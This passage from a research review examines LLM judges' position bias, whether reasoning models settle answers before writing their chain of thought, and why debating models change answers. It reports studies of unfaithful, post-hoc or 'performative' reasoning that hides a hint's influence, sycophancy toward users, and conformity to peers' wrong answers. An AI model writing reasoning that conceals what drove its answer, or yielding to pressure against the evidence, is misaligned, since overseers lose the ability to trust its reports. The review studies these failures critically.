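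Suttle and Lillis then reran the trials between two of the advocates, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, with the parties in the opposite order. This changed the outcome in 11 percent of trials for the steadiest judge and 58 percent for the least steady. A changed outcome means that the judge chose the same position twice, either the first party both times or the second. Combining the share of reversals with the share of rulings for the first party shows roughly how often each happened:

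| Judge | Same party in both orders | First position both times | Second position both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (larger reasoning budget) | 89% | 7% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B (with reasoning) | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 65% | 3% | 32% |
| GPT-5 nano (minimal reasoning) | 42% | 30% | 28% |

Qwen3-8B leaned toward the first party and Mistral Small strongly toward the second. GPT-5 nano had the most reversals but almost no overall preference for either position. A judge guessing at random would reverse half its rulings and divide the reversals evenly, so GPT-5 nano's record looks more like guessing than like fixation or recency. Eight of the 20 judges had a statistically significant position bias, three toward the first party and five toward the second.

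Some of the reversals are noise. As a baseline, Suttle and Lillis repeatedly asked each judge to decide without any arguments, and found that it gave its most common answer between 71 and 97 percent of the time. They conclude that reversing the order changed rulings much more than repetition did in almost all cases, but this is too strong for some judges. If a judge gives its usual answer 89 percent of the time, two runs can give different answers in up to about 20 percent of trials ($2 \times 0.89 \times 0.11$). Gemini 3.1 Pro with a smaller reasoning budget had exactly that consistency and reversed only 11 percent of its rulings, so noise could explain them all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its larger reasoning budget was 97 percent consistent, which allows for about 6 percent disagreement, but it reversed 18 percent, so order does seem to matter for that judge. Rerunning the same arguments in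 the same order would be a better control, because reading two opposing arguments may itself make rulings less stable.

A further test distinguished judges that have a stable position from judges that can't tell arguments apart. Each judge first decided a case without arguments, then read one argument for the opposite result. GPT-5 nano, which had seemed the hardest to persuade when two advocates competed, changed its ruling in about 80 percent of these cases, compared with 11 percent or fewer for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5 nano's apparent independence therefore came from failing to choose between opposing arguments, while Gemini seems to have had a stable position.

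Showing judges their own earlier ruling had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5, again at its larger reasoning budget, changed its ruling in 11 percent of cases when it saw only the opposing argument, but in 55 percent when the prompt also included its first decision as part of a conversation. GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning changed its ruling less often when it saw its first decision, in 11 percent of cases rather than 17. Kumaran and colleagues had found that Gemma tended to keep a first answer it could see, so a visible early verdict evidently anchors some models but not others. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's result to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, because the user presented the opposing argument in the conversation.

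### Early impressions in JuryBench

An unchanged verdict is weaker evidence of a fixed early impression than it may appear. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) describes JuryBench, in which 20 models played jurors with various backgrounds and politics in 500 invented criminal cases. Each simulated juror decided every case with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. Adding the statement left the verdict's severity unchanged in 68 to 86 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. Wu interprets this as a sign of "sticky early impressions", like those some researchers have reported in human jurors.

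But the experiment did not vary the order of the material, and the jurors did not deliberate. The verdicts with and without the statement came from separate runs, so a model reading the statement had no earlier verdict to stick to. The result shows that the statements had limited influence, which may be reasonable, since a plea for sympathy often adds little evidence. The statements sometimes backfired, and Qwen3 chose a harsher verdict with the statement in 19 percent of comparisons and a milder one in 11 percent. Placing the statement before the prosecution's evidence in half the runs and after it in the rest would test the effect of early impressions more directly.

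### How measurement can exaggerate position bias

The way researchers read a model's verdict can produce an order effect. They can let a judge model write out its reasoning and take the verdict from the text, or they can use a forced readout, which makes the model answer at once. In the version that needs the least computation, a program looks at the model's scores for the first token of its reply and picks whichever verdict label scores higher, even if the model would have started its reply with something else.

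Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, compared forced readouts with written verdicts from small open-weight judges choosing the better of two responses. The instructions asked for a single character, but the three Qwen3 models often started to reason instead. On the 924 pairs where they would not have opened with a verdict in both orders, swapping the responses reversed the forced readout 89.7 percent of the time and the written verdict 47.5 percent of the time. In 827 of the 829 pairs where the forced readout reversed, it favored whichever response came first.

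An auditor using the forced readout would therefore report a strong primacy effect, much of which came from interrupting the model before it reached a verdict. Checking the judge's accuracy would not reveal the mistake. The two methods differed by less than one point of accuracy in seven of ten conditions, because a judge that always picks the first response is still right half the time when every pair appears in both orders. Even the 47.5 percent is close to what coin tosses would give, so on these difficult pairs it may reflect guessing more than bias toward a position.

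The labels also affect the measured reversal rate. When Villuri and colleagues changed them from X and Y to 1 and 2, the rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 51 to 78 percent, even though they let the model write an answer whenever it didn't open with a verdict. Suttle and Lillis avoided the forced readout by taking each ruling from the last line of the judge's written decision. This can change the recorded ruling even when a judge does open with a verdict. Villuri and colleagues found that in up to 5.5 percent of such cases, depending on the model, the judge started with one letter and then reasoned its way to the other.

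## When a single model reasons toward an answer it already has

Early verdicts are easier to detect in a single model than in a jury, because researchers can stop the model after any sentence, ask for its answer and inspect its internal activity. If the model had its answer before it wrote anything, the written reasoning may be a rationalization.

Two studies from 2023 started this line of research. Turpin and colleagues used prompts to bias models toward certain answers and found that the models wrote convincing reasoning for those answers without mentioning the bias. Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. This sometimes changed the final answer, but larger models sometimes gave the same answer regardless of the altered reasoning. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models built before developers began training them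 to reason at length, though later researchers still use their methods.

### Three ways to look for an early answer

In a forced readout, the experimenter cuts off the model's reasoning after a sentence, adds the marker that normally ends the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records what the model writes next. Doing this after each of $n$ sentences gives a series of answers $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$, where $A_0$ is the answer with no reasoning. A model that gives 595 at every point on the gem problem may not have needed the written arithmetic, while one that gives 350, then 420, and 595 only at the end probably did. Interrupting the model can itself change its answer, as it did with Villuri and colleagues' judges.

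A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict the answer from the model's activations. The experimenter records the activations at a fixed point, such as the last token before the reasoning, for several hundred yes-or-no questions. The experimenter then sorts them by the answer the model eventually gave. In the simplest version, the probe is the difference between the two averages,

$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}},$$

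and the more closely a new question's activations point in the direction of $\mathbf{w}$, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". Researchers usually report a score called AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. A useless probe gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

Steering changes the activations while the model writes, to test whether the model uses what a probe finds. At each token, the experimenter replaces the activations $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{w}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. If the answer flips, $\mathbf{w}$ may influence it. But any large enough push can disrupt a model, so the experimenter also tries random directions of the same length.

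### Answers that exist before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso applied all these ideas to five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The questions asked whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports was plausible. They also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, or with altered reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer without stating it. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

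| Task | Probe AUC before reasoning | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Answers changed when reasoning removed | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points | 7% | 68% |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | −0.2 points | 1% | 18% |
| Sports | 0.91 | 9.4 points | 24% | 36% |
| Logic | 0.75 | 9.7 points | 6% | 32% |

On the first two tasks, the probe predicted the final answer almost perfectly and the reasoning added almost nothing to accuracy, which is good evidence that the models reached a verdict early. But misleading reasoning changed two-thirds of the answers on the anachronism task, so these early verdicts were defaults that the models could still abandon. Finding an early verdict therefore does not establish that the reasoning merely ratified it.

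Steering along the probe's direction often flipped the answer, and did so more often than steering in random directions in every model and task. Cox and colleagues found that some steered models made up facts to fit the new answer. One supported a false claim about sports by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others reasoned correctly but gave an answer that did not follow from their reasoning. One restated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called that statement implausible.

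Cox and colleagues argue that a model whose reasoning had broken down could not invent facts so well suited to its answer. This is convincing for the invented facts, but they made up only part of the output. The researchers used a model to sort a random sample of 200 flipped responses. In 47, the premises were false but supported the conclusion, and in 40 they were true but didn't support it. In another 108, the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow from them, which looks more like damage from the steering. The steering also continued through the final answer, so it may have changed the answer directly instead of changing an earlier decision.

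The results were different for GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering had a negligible effect on the answers. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models work out more of the answer in their written reasoning. The steering method may also be too weak for this model. Either way, the probe's success on anachronisms doesn't establish that this model reaches an early verdict.

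Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used hints to create cases in which a model's stated reasons leave out a real cause of its answer. They asked three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model itself, or a tag in the prompt marking one option as correct. They call a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, resistant if it kept an answer other than the hinted one, and aligned if it would have chosen the hinted option anyway. Models rarely switched to an option the hint didn't favor, so ordinary instability can't explain most of the switches to the hinted option.

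Mirtaheri and Belkin kept only responses whose reasoning did not mention the hint. Their probes used activations from before the first word of reasoning to predict which responses would be motivated, with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.82. These probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano, which read the full reasoning, on the narrower task of telling motivated responses from aligned ones. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

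These early predictions are well above chance but far from reliable, and they don't show that the model had already chosen the hinted answer. The probe may have detected that the model was unsure about the question and therefore easy to sway. Another probe was trained to identify the hinted option. In one setting, its accuracy was 99 percent at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to chance in the middle, and rose to 95 percent near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin interpret this as the model returning to the hint as it prepares to answer. However, at the end of the reasoning such probes could identify the hinted option even when the model hadn't followed it, so their accuracy doesn't show that the model had chosen that option.

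### Answers that the model works out as it writes

On arithmetic word problems, by contrast, the evidence suggests that models rarely have the answer before they reason. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested Qwen 2.5-3B on 200 problems like the gem problem and forced an answer after each step. The model got 1.5 percent right with no reasoning, 2 percent after one step, 14 percent after two, 27 percent after three and 56 percent with its full reasoning. Of the roughly 112 problems it solved, it had the right answer after the first step in only 4, or 3.5 percent. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figure was 4.1 percent.

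These models evidently needed the written steps. But the figure of under 5 percent applies only to the first step, and by the third step the smaller model's accuracy was already about half its final level. The figure also covers only problems the model ended up solving, so it can't show whether the model settled early on the answers it got wrong.

Garcia also found that models treat reasoning differently when they read it as a finished text. When correct working ended in a line stating a wrong answer, the 3B model followed that line 63 percent of the time, the 7B model always did, and Qwen 2.5-32B did 1 percent of the time. This complicates experiments like Lanham and colleagues', which damage part of the reasoning to test whether accuracy drops. Damaging the last third of a solution reduced the 3B model's accuracy by 76 points, but by only 4 points after Garcia removed the line that stated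 the answer. Much of the original drop therefore depended on where the answer was printed, so it is little evidence of where the model had worked it out.

A model can also settle on its answer partway through its reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced three reasoning models to answer after every sentence and measured each model's confidence $p_i$ in its answer after sentence $i$. They call the sentence with the largest jump in confidence, $p_i - p_{i-1}$, the commitment boundary. In one set of traces, this jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. The boundary came after 13 to 23 percent of the reasoning tokens in Google's Gemma 4 and after 43 to 68 percent in GPT-OSS 20B.

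The model's answer depended much more on its reasoning before the boundary than after it. When Scalena and colleagues altered 20 percent of the numbers in the reasoning before the boundary and forced an answer, GPT-OSS 20B kept its original answer in 61 percent of runs, compared with 95 percent when they altered the same share after the boundary. The model sometimes held another answer with high confidence before the boundary and then gave it up, but its answer hardly changed afterward, even though it often wrote as if it were rechecking its work.

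Scalena and colleagues conclude that these later steps have little or no effect on the answer. That is true of the steps the model wrote, but different steps could have changed the answer. When the researchers altered half the numbers after the boundary, the answer changed in 28 percent of runs. As with objections from a peer, we can learn whether the model responds to its checks only from a check that ought to fail.

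This study can't show how often models have an answer before they start, because it excluded every question that the model answered correctly without reasoning. Its results concern models that worked out an answer and then kept writing. This isn't rationalization in the usual sense, because the text still contains the reasons that produced the answer, followed by a lot of material that contributed little to it.

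### How much text comes after the answer

Many studies of early answers aim to reduce computing costs, so they count the tokens a model writes after reaching its answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that these tokens made up 41 to 52 percent of reasoning tokens across five reasoning models. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed during the reasoning in only 32 percent of cases. On average, the model wrote another 760 tokens after that answer last changed.

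Neither result shows that all this text was useless, because researchers can identify the last change of answer only in hindsight. Min and colleagues tested an existing rule that stops a model once consecutive forced answers agree. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the rule reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 83.3 percent to zero. The model could evidently repeat a wrong answer several times in a row and still go on to find the right one. Min and colleagues' own method, which also waits until the reasoning becomes repetitive, used 26 percent fewer tokens on average without losing accuracy. That reduction is well short of the 41 to 52 percent of tokens that came after the answer first appeared.

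Forced answers also fluctuate. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, Datta and colleagues counted about three brief changes per trace, where the answer switched and then returned within a few sentences. They treat these as noise and recommend counting a new answer only once it has lasted for several steps. Their 32 percent is also an average over very different tasks. The answer almost never changed when the model had to choose a software tool, but it changed about half the time on multiple-choice questions.

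### Why the findings differ

Task difficulty explains much of the disagreement. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forced readouts, probes and a monitor on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The monitor was another model that read the reasoning so far and identified which answer, if any, that reasoning had reached. Probes and forced readouts could predict the final answer from the start on MMLU, a broad test that relies mainly on recall. The monitor could do so only much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

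Boppana and colleagues compare how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rise as the model reasons. A difference near zero means the text reveals the answer about as fast as the model arrives at it. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its internal activity even on the hard questions.

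They call reasoning performative when a model is already confident in its answer but writes as if it were still deciding. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90 percent throughout. In one example, the model wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

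"Performative" may be too strong, because a confident model can still really be checking its answer. In another example, about a line of Python code, the probe gave 90 percent confidence to an answer that was right for Python 2. The model then noticed that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. Expressions of doubt or sudden realization were also about half as common per step in the consistently confident responses as in the others, so they seem to partly reflect real uncertainty.

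Models differ too. Probe accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 started near chance on MMLU and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. This fits the difficulty explanation, since a small model may have to work out an answer that a large model can recall from memory. But Scalena and colleagues found that the model family affected where the commitment boundary fell more than the task did, so how a model was trained probably matters as well.

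The readout method also affects the result. A forced guess among four options matches the final answer a quarter of the time by luck, while a guess at a number almost never does, so Garcia's word problems were always likely to show fewer early answers than a multiple-choice test. In Boppana and colleagues' experiment, simple probes that read one token at a time performed near chance, while probes that combined information from many tokens succeeded. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that there was no early answer. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) also distinguishes probes that predict whether the model will be right from probes that detect when its preference becomes stable.

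Even on questions that call for judgment, reasoning may mostly add confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports on EF-32B, a model that predicts future events. On 67 percent of test questions, the model gave the same answer when forced to respond immediately as it usually gave after reasoning. On about two-thirds of questions, reasoning put more probability on the leading answer. Reasoning changed a third of the answers but raised accuracy by only 1.9 points, so many of the changes must have been from one wrong answer to another or from right to wrong.

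### Confirmation bias in written reasoning

An early leaning can also shape the reasoning itself. People show confirmation bias when they look for and interpret information in ways that support what they already believe. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for the same pattern in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took the probabilities that a model gave to the answer options without reasoning as its prior belief, $B$, and divided its work on a question $Q$ into writing a rationale $R$ and choosing an answer $A$:

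$$P(A, R \mid Q, B) = P(R \mid Q, B)\; P(A \mid Q, R, B).$$

The prior belief can therefore affect both which reasons the model writes and how it uses them to choose an answer. To detect the first effect, Wan and colleagues had four stronger models judge which answer each rationale supported. When Mistral-7B started with a strong belief on a test of everyday knowledge, its rationales were shorter, supported its original answer more often, and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the alternatives. When it started out confidently wrong, reasoning seldom corrected it. After writing a rationale, the model sometimes chose a different answer from the one the rationale supported, mainly when its initial belief was weak.

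This evidence is correlational and has a simpler explanation. If a model is confidently wrong about a fact, its reasoning will probably contain the same error, because the belief and the reasoning come from the same training. The model can then reason without bias from that false premise to the same wrong answer. Easy questions would also produce strong beliefs, short rationales and unchanged answers.

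If the trouble lies in what the model recalls, reasoning should help more when the prompt supplies the relevant facts. Wan and colleagues provide limited evidence on this. On one set of questions, adding the facts increased the benefit of reasoning from 3.5 to 7.4 points for Mistral-7B and from 2.6 to 5.7 for Llama3-8B, but reduced it from 3.5 to 2.6 for OLMo2-7B. This result doesn't distinguish biased recall from simple ignorance either. Reasoning helped much more on algebra problems, where the model can calculate an answer it couldn't have remembered. It raised OLMo2-7B's accuracy on them from 24 to 53 percent. The Martingale Score, designed by He and colleagues, is a more direct test because it measures whether reasoning predictably strengthens a model's initial belief.

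### When further reasoning loses a right answer

Continued reasoning can also make an answer worse. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish verbose overthinking, where a model reaches the right answer and keeps writing without losing it, from harmful overthinking, where it ends up with a wrong one. They made several models that reason about images and text give an answer after every step. Harmful overthinking occurred on 11 percent of multiple-choice questions and 24 percent of open-ended questions. If each model had stopped the first time its forced answer was right, its accuracy would have been nearly 10 percentage points higher on average.

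That comparison overstates the harm, because stopping at the first right answer also counts lucky guesses. A model guessing at random among four options has a 94 percent chance of hitting the right one at least once in ten readouts ($1 - 0.75^{10}$). Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should make harmful overthinking more common on multiple-choice questions than on open ones, but they found it less common. This suggests that much of the effect on open questions is real, but the problem remains in the multiple-choice figures.

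*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) separates the answer a model would give now from the one it will end with. Let $\pi_t$ be the probability that the current answer is right if the model stops at step $t$, and $\Phi_t$ the probability that its eventual answer will be right if it continues. Stopping changes expected accuracy by $\pi_t - \Phi_t$. For example, suppose two models each have a 50 percent chance of ending with the right answer. If the first model's current answer has a 75 percent chance of being right and the second's has a 25 percent chance, the first should stop and the second should continue.

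A forecast of the eventual answer can't show whether further reasoning helps or hurts. An accurate forecast already reflects what the remaining reasoning is likely to do, so $\Phi_t$ is a martingale in either case. A steady forecast is therefore no evidence that further reasoning is harmless.

To measure the harm of reasoning past a correct answer, Zhou and colleagues found 379 places where a small DeepSeek-R1 model had the right answer to a mathematics problem, and made it continue four times from each. Its accuracy fell from 100 to 96.4 percent. In 348 of these cases, all four continuations kept the right answer, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. A perfect rule for when to stop would have raised the model's overall accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points, and a larger version's by 2.5.

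Accuracy often appears to fall as reasoning gets longer because attempts that are already right tend to finish early and drop out of the average. If three of four models have the right answer and two of those three finish early, accuracy among the models still reasoning drops from 75 to 50 percent, even though no answer has changed. In the small DeepSeek-R1 model, accuracy among unfinished attempts fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Attempts that kept going improved by 8.5 points, but the departure of attempts that were already right lowered the average by 16.8 points.

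Finally, Zhou and colleagues tried to talk the model out of right answers. At 90 points, they inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that it had made an error and presenting a wrong answer as the correct one. When forced to answer immediately, the model was right only 32 percent of the time and gave the planted answer 64 percent of the time. When it could continue reasoning, it ended with the right answer 93.6 percent of the time, almost the same as the 94.4 percent without the planted sentence. The model nearly always returned to the right answer once it had room to check the claim. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing immediate and eventual answers in the same way when models exchange arguments.

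## Why debating models change their answers

Two experiments on debating models differed in how often answers changed. On opinion questions, Qian found that models nearly always ended with the answer they started with. On factual questions, Hao and colleagues found that copies of GPT-4o changed 37 percent of their answers without seeing anything from a peer. Both results offer little evidence that peers' arguments change answers. A third experiment, which stopped models just after they had read their peers' messages, suggests that the arguments do change answers, often before the model has written anything.

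### Disagreement without a change of answer

Qian used 50 survey questions on political and social issues, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. In each committee, two or three models first answered independently, each with a choice and a paragraph of reasons, and then replied to one another for four or five turns. Some committees were three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, some were three related OpenAI models, and some combined Terra with two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. At each turn, Qian told the speaker to look for common ground (friendly), told it to stress-test every position (hostile), or gave no instruction about tone.

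Qian then examined each debate at five levels, called layers:

| Layer | What Qian measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | How far a model said it agreed with its peer's message | "Strongly agree" in 70.7–96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5–19.3% of hostile ones |
| B | How far an outside model judged that the reply agreed | Same rating as the self-report in 81.8–92.2% of replies |
| C | Whether the model's answer changed after one turn | Changed in 4.1–5.2% of turns |
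| D | How strongly the two open-weight models held their answers and reasons | Answers stayed near certain, but Qwen endorsed its earlier reasons less after pushback |
| E | Whether the last answer matched the first | Matched in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

The hostile instruction changed what models wrote about each other's arguments far more than it changed their answers. On the university question, for example, Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed with the statement. Under a hostile instruction, Terra objected to Inkling's claim that university is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted the correction and rewrote its reasons but kept its answer.

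Inkling had no reason to change its answer because Terra gave the same one. Qian did not select for questions on which the models disagreed, and even without a tone instruction, the models strongly agreed with 65 to 92 percent of the messages they replied to. The high share of unchanged answers is therefore weak evidence of how models respond to real opposition.

After pushback from a peer, models in Qian's two-member debates switched answers in roughly 22 percent of turns in the all-OpenAI committees and 12 percent in the mixed ones, well above the overall rate of 4 to 5 percent. Nearly all these switches came when the model reported agreeing with the pushback. When it still disagreed, it switched at most 3.1 percent of the time. But the model gave its agreement rating and its new answer in the same reply, so the link between them doesn't show what persuaded it. Qian also had no reflection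 control for these turns, so some of the switches may be ordinary instability.

In one debate, the models were asked whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Terra first chose "not a moral issue", arguing that an orientation harms nobody. Inkling replied that survey respondents take the question to be about real relationships, and that Terra's choice could look evasive. Terra called this persuasive and switched to "morally acceptable". Terra seems to have really changed its mind, though more about how to read the question than about the morality of homosexuality.

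In a further test, Qian secretly told one model to oppose whatever its peer had just concluded. The peers disagreed much more in return, but they changed their answers in only 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 6.4 percent in normal debates. Qian concludes that forced disagreement is no substitute for giving models different information. The result also fits a more favorable reading. A model told to oppose a sound conclusion will often make a weak case, and a peer that updates on reasons should then keep its answer.

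### Answers that change without a peer

Hao and colleagues had each copy of GPT-4o reconsider every disputed question in three parallel runs: alone, with its peers' answers, and with their answers and reasoning. All three runs started from the same first answer and used the same request to reconsider, so comparing them separates the effect of peers from the effect of being asked again.

The copies changed 2,436 of 5,200 answers, or 47 percent, when they could see their peers' answers. In 1,342 of these cases, the same copy had also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. Without this reflection control, a researcher might credit the peers with all 2,436 changes. Only 960 were the conformity described earlier, in which a copy kept its answer when reconsidering alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing it.

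A single control run can't identify every unstable answer. A copy that changes its answer half the time will keep it in the control half the time, and may then change it by chance in the run with peers, which could make the count too high. The count could also be too low, because a copy that happened to change its answer in the control is excluded even if its peers would have swayed it. Repeating the control several times would show how large these errors are.

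Models also differ greatly in how stable their answers are. When reconsidering the same set of questions alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 percent of its disputed answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 percent. Seeing its peers' answers reduced Qwen3-Plus's rate to 48 percent, so peers seem to have made its answers more stable overall, even though some moved toward theirs.

Conformity helped about as often as it hurt. Of the 960 switches, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. The 487 switches that required the peers' reasons produced slightly more new errors than corrections. In these cases, the models had already kept their answers after reconsidering and after seeing the peers' answers, so the result doesn't show that reasons are worse than bare answers.

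Peers can correct a copy only if at least one of them is right. Among the copies that were wrong and kept their answer alone, 49 percent had no peer with the right answer, and only 11 percent faced a majority that had it. Hao and colleagues tested this by giving 250 copies that had started out wrong constructed answers from four peers, without reasons. The copies ended up right 6 percent of the time when no peer was right, 14 percent with one right peer, 61 percent with two and 89 percent with three. They were evidently responding to how many peers gave each answer, which can be sensible, as the earlier Bayesian example showed.

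### Stubborn on opinions, unstable on facts?

The two experiments do differ, but much of the gap between 37 percent and 5 percent comes from how the researchers chose their questions. Hao and colleagues asked the copies to reconsider only the questions on which the five had disagreed. These were about one in five, and GPT-4o was least sure of them. If the copies had kept all their answers when asked about the rest, they would have changed 7.8 percent of their answers overall, which equals the highest rate in any of Qian's settings. The true figure must be higher, since some unanimous answers would also have changed. On the science questions mentioned earlier, which included undisputed ones, a request to reconsider changed 16.7 percent of the answers.

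The instructions also pushed models in opposite directions. Hao and colleagues asked their models to reconsider, which produced more changes than a neutral request to answer again. Qian told models that their position could stay the same and that they shouldn't change it just because someone asked them to report it. Qian's models were also much newer than GPT-4o.

Uncertainty probably explains part of what remains. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured how unsure seven models were before anyone challenged them. They asked most models each question 100 times and computed the entropy of the answers,

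$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a),$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of runs that gave answer $a$. If all the runs agree, $H$ is 0, and if they split evenly between two answers, it is 1. A simulated user then suggested a different, wrong answer. On economics questions, the models switched to it 10 percent of the time when $H$ was 0 and 38 percent when it was higher. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 7 and 77 percent. The effect was weaker on medical diagnosis, where models switched 29 percent of the time even when every run had agreed.

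This came from a user's pushback, not from debate, and uncertainty doesn't fully explain opinions either. Before stating a view, Qwen3.8-27B gave an average probability of only 46 percent to the option it later chose. Once its answer and reasons were in the prompt, the average was 93 percent. Qian attributes the increase to the model having stated an answer, but the reasons may also have contributed. Hao and colleagues showed their copies only the earlier choice, without the reasons for it.

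Other experiments confirm that seeing its own earlier text can keep a model from changing its answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had a model answer a factual question correctly, then had three scripted peers all assert the same wrong answer. Qwen3.5-4B adopted the wrong answer on 8 percent of questions when the prompt showed its own earlier answer, and on 89 percent when a placeholder hid it. Kumaran and colleagues found the same tendency in Gemma, but it was far weaker.

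*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that models' opinions aren't unusually hard to change. The study used the same debate format for factual, moral and safety questions. In Qwen3.5-9B, compared with agents that reflected alone, debate raised the share of groups that ended unanimous by 37 percentage points on moral dilemmas, 34 on public policy and 20 on questions from academic disciplines. Opinions probably moved more than facts because the researchers wrote dilemmas with defensible arguments on both sides. On moral questions with an obvious answer, debate changed almost nothing. Models therefore seem to keep their answers mainly when they all start on the same side or can reread their own arguments, and to change them when they were unsure from the start.

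### What in a peer's message changes the answer

If a debater responds to reasons, a message with a better argument should move it further than one with a worse argument or none. Hao and colleagues tested part of this by giving a model one peer with a fixed wrong answer and varying how the peer supported it. The model adopted the wrong answer in these shares of 500 cases:

| What the peer gave | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
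|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and empty reasoning | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and a plausible false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The empty reasoning consisted of remarks that would fit any question, such as that the answer suited the overall context. Compared with a bare claim of correctness, it raised GPT-4o's adoption rate by 13 points, so the mere appearance of an argument was enough to influence that model. It lowered DeepSeek's rate by 12 points, which would be expected if a model treats an empty defense as a sign that the answer has no better one.

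In all three models, an argument about the question itself changed answers more often than empty text did. The argument was about 100 tokens longer, so length may explain some of the difference. Because the peer's answer was always wrong, the experiment shows that models respond to plausible content but doesn't show that they can tell a sound argument from a plausible bad one. The rates are high partly because Hao and colleagues picked cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead.

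Ni and Zou provide a sharper contrast by scripting peers to give the same wrong answer for different reasons. Their questions required two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Three peers always answered Rome. Llama-3.1-8B switched to their answer 90 percent of the time when they gave no reason, 97 percent when they said the church was in Italy, and only 8 percent when they correctly placed it in Spain but called Rome the capital of Spain. For Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 39, 49 and 6 percent. The number of peers and their answer stayed the same, so simple conformity can't explain the drop. The models may have detected the false step, or the word "Spain" may have made Madrid a more likely answer, but either way, what the peers wrote mattered. Gemma-4-E4B, though, switched about as often when peers gave the wrong capital for the right country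 as when they gave no reason.

Batra and colleagues took real messages apart in debates among three copies of a model. They measured influence as a change in the margin

$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X),$$

where $X$ is the agent's earlier answer and $Y$ is its peer's. They read both probabilities right after the agent had seen the message. On Qwen3.5-9B, the peer's final answer alone raised the margin by 0.59, which multiplies the odds of $Y$ over $X$ by 1.8. The reasoning without the final answer line raised it by 1.31, multiplying the odds by 3.7. They conclude that reasoning carried 69 percent of the influence on Qwen and 60 percent on Gemma-4-E4B. These shares are probably too high as a measure of the argument's own effect, because reasoning usually gives away the answer it leads to even after someone deletes the last line.

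Who a message came from also affected the models' answers. Batra and colleagues described a peer as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong or a poor record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds that the model gave the peer's answer by 1.8 in Qwen, 2.4 in Llama-3.1-8B and 6.7 in Gemma. Changing the status from member of the public to professor multiplied those odds by 1.08, 1.01 and 2.2 in the same models. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. It is reasonable for the record to matter more than the status, because past accuracy is better evidence about an answer.

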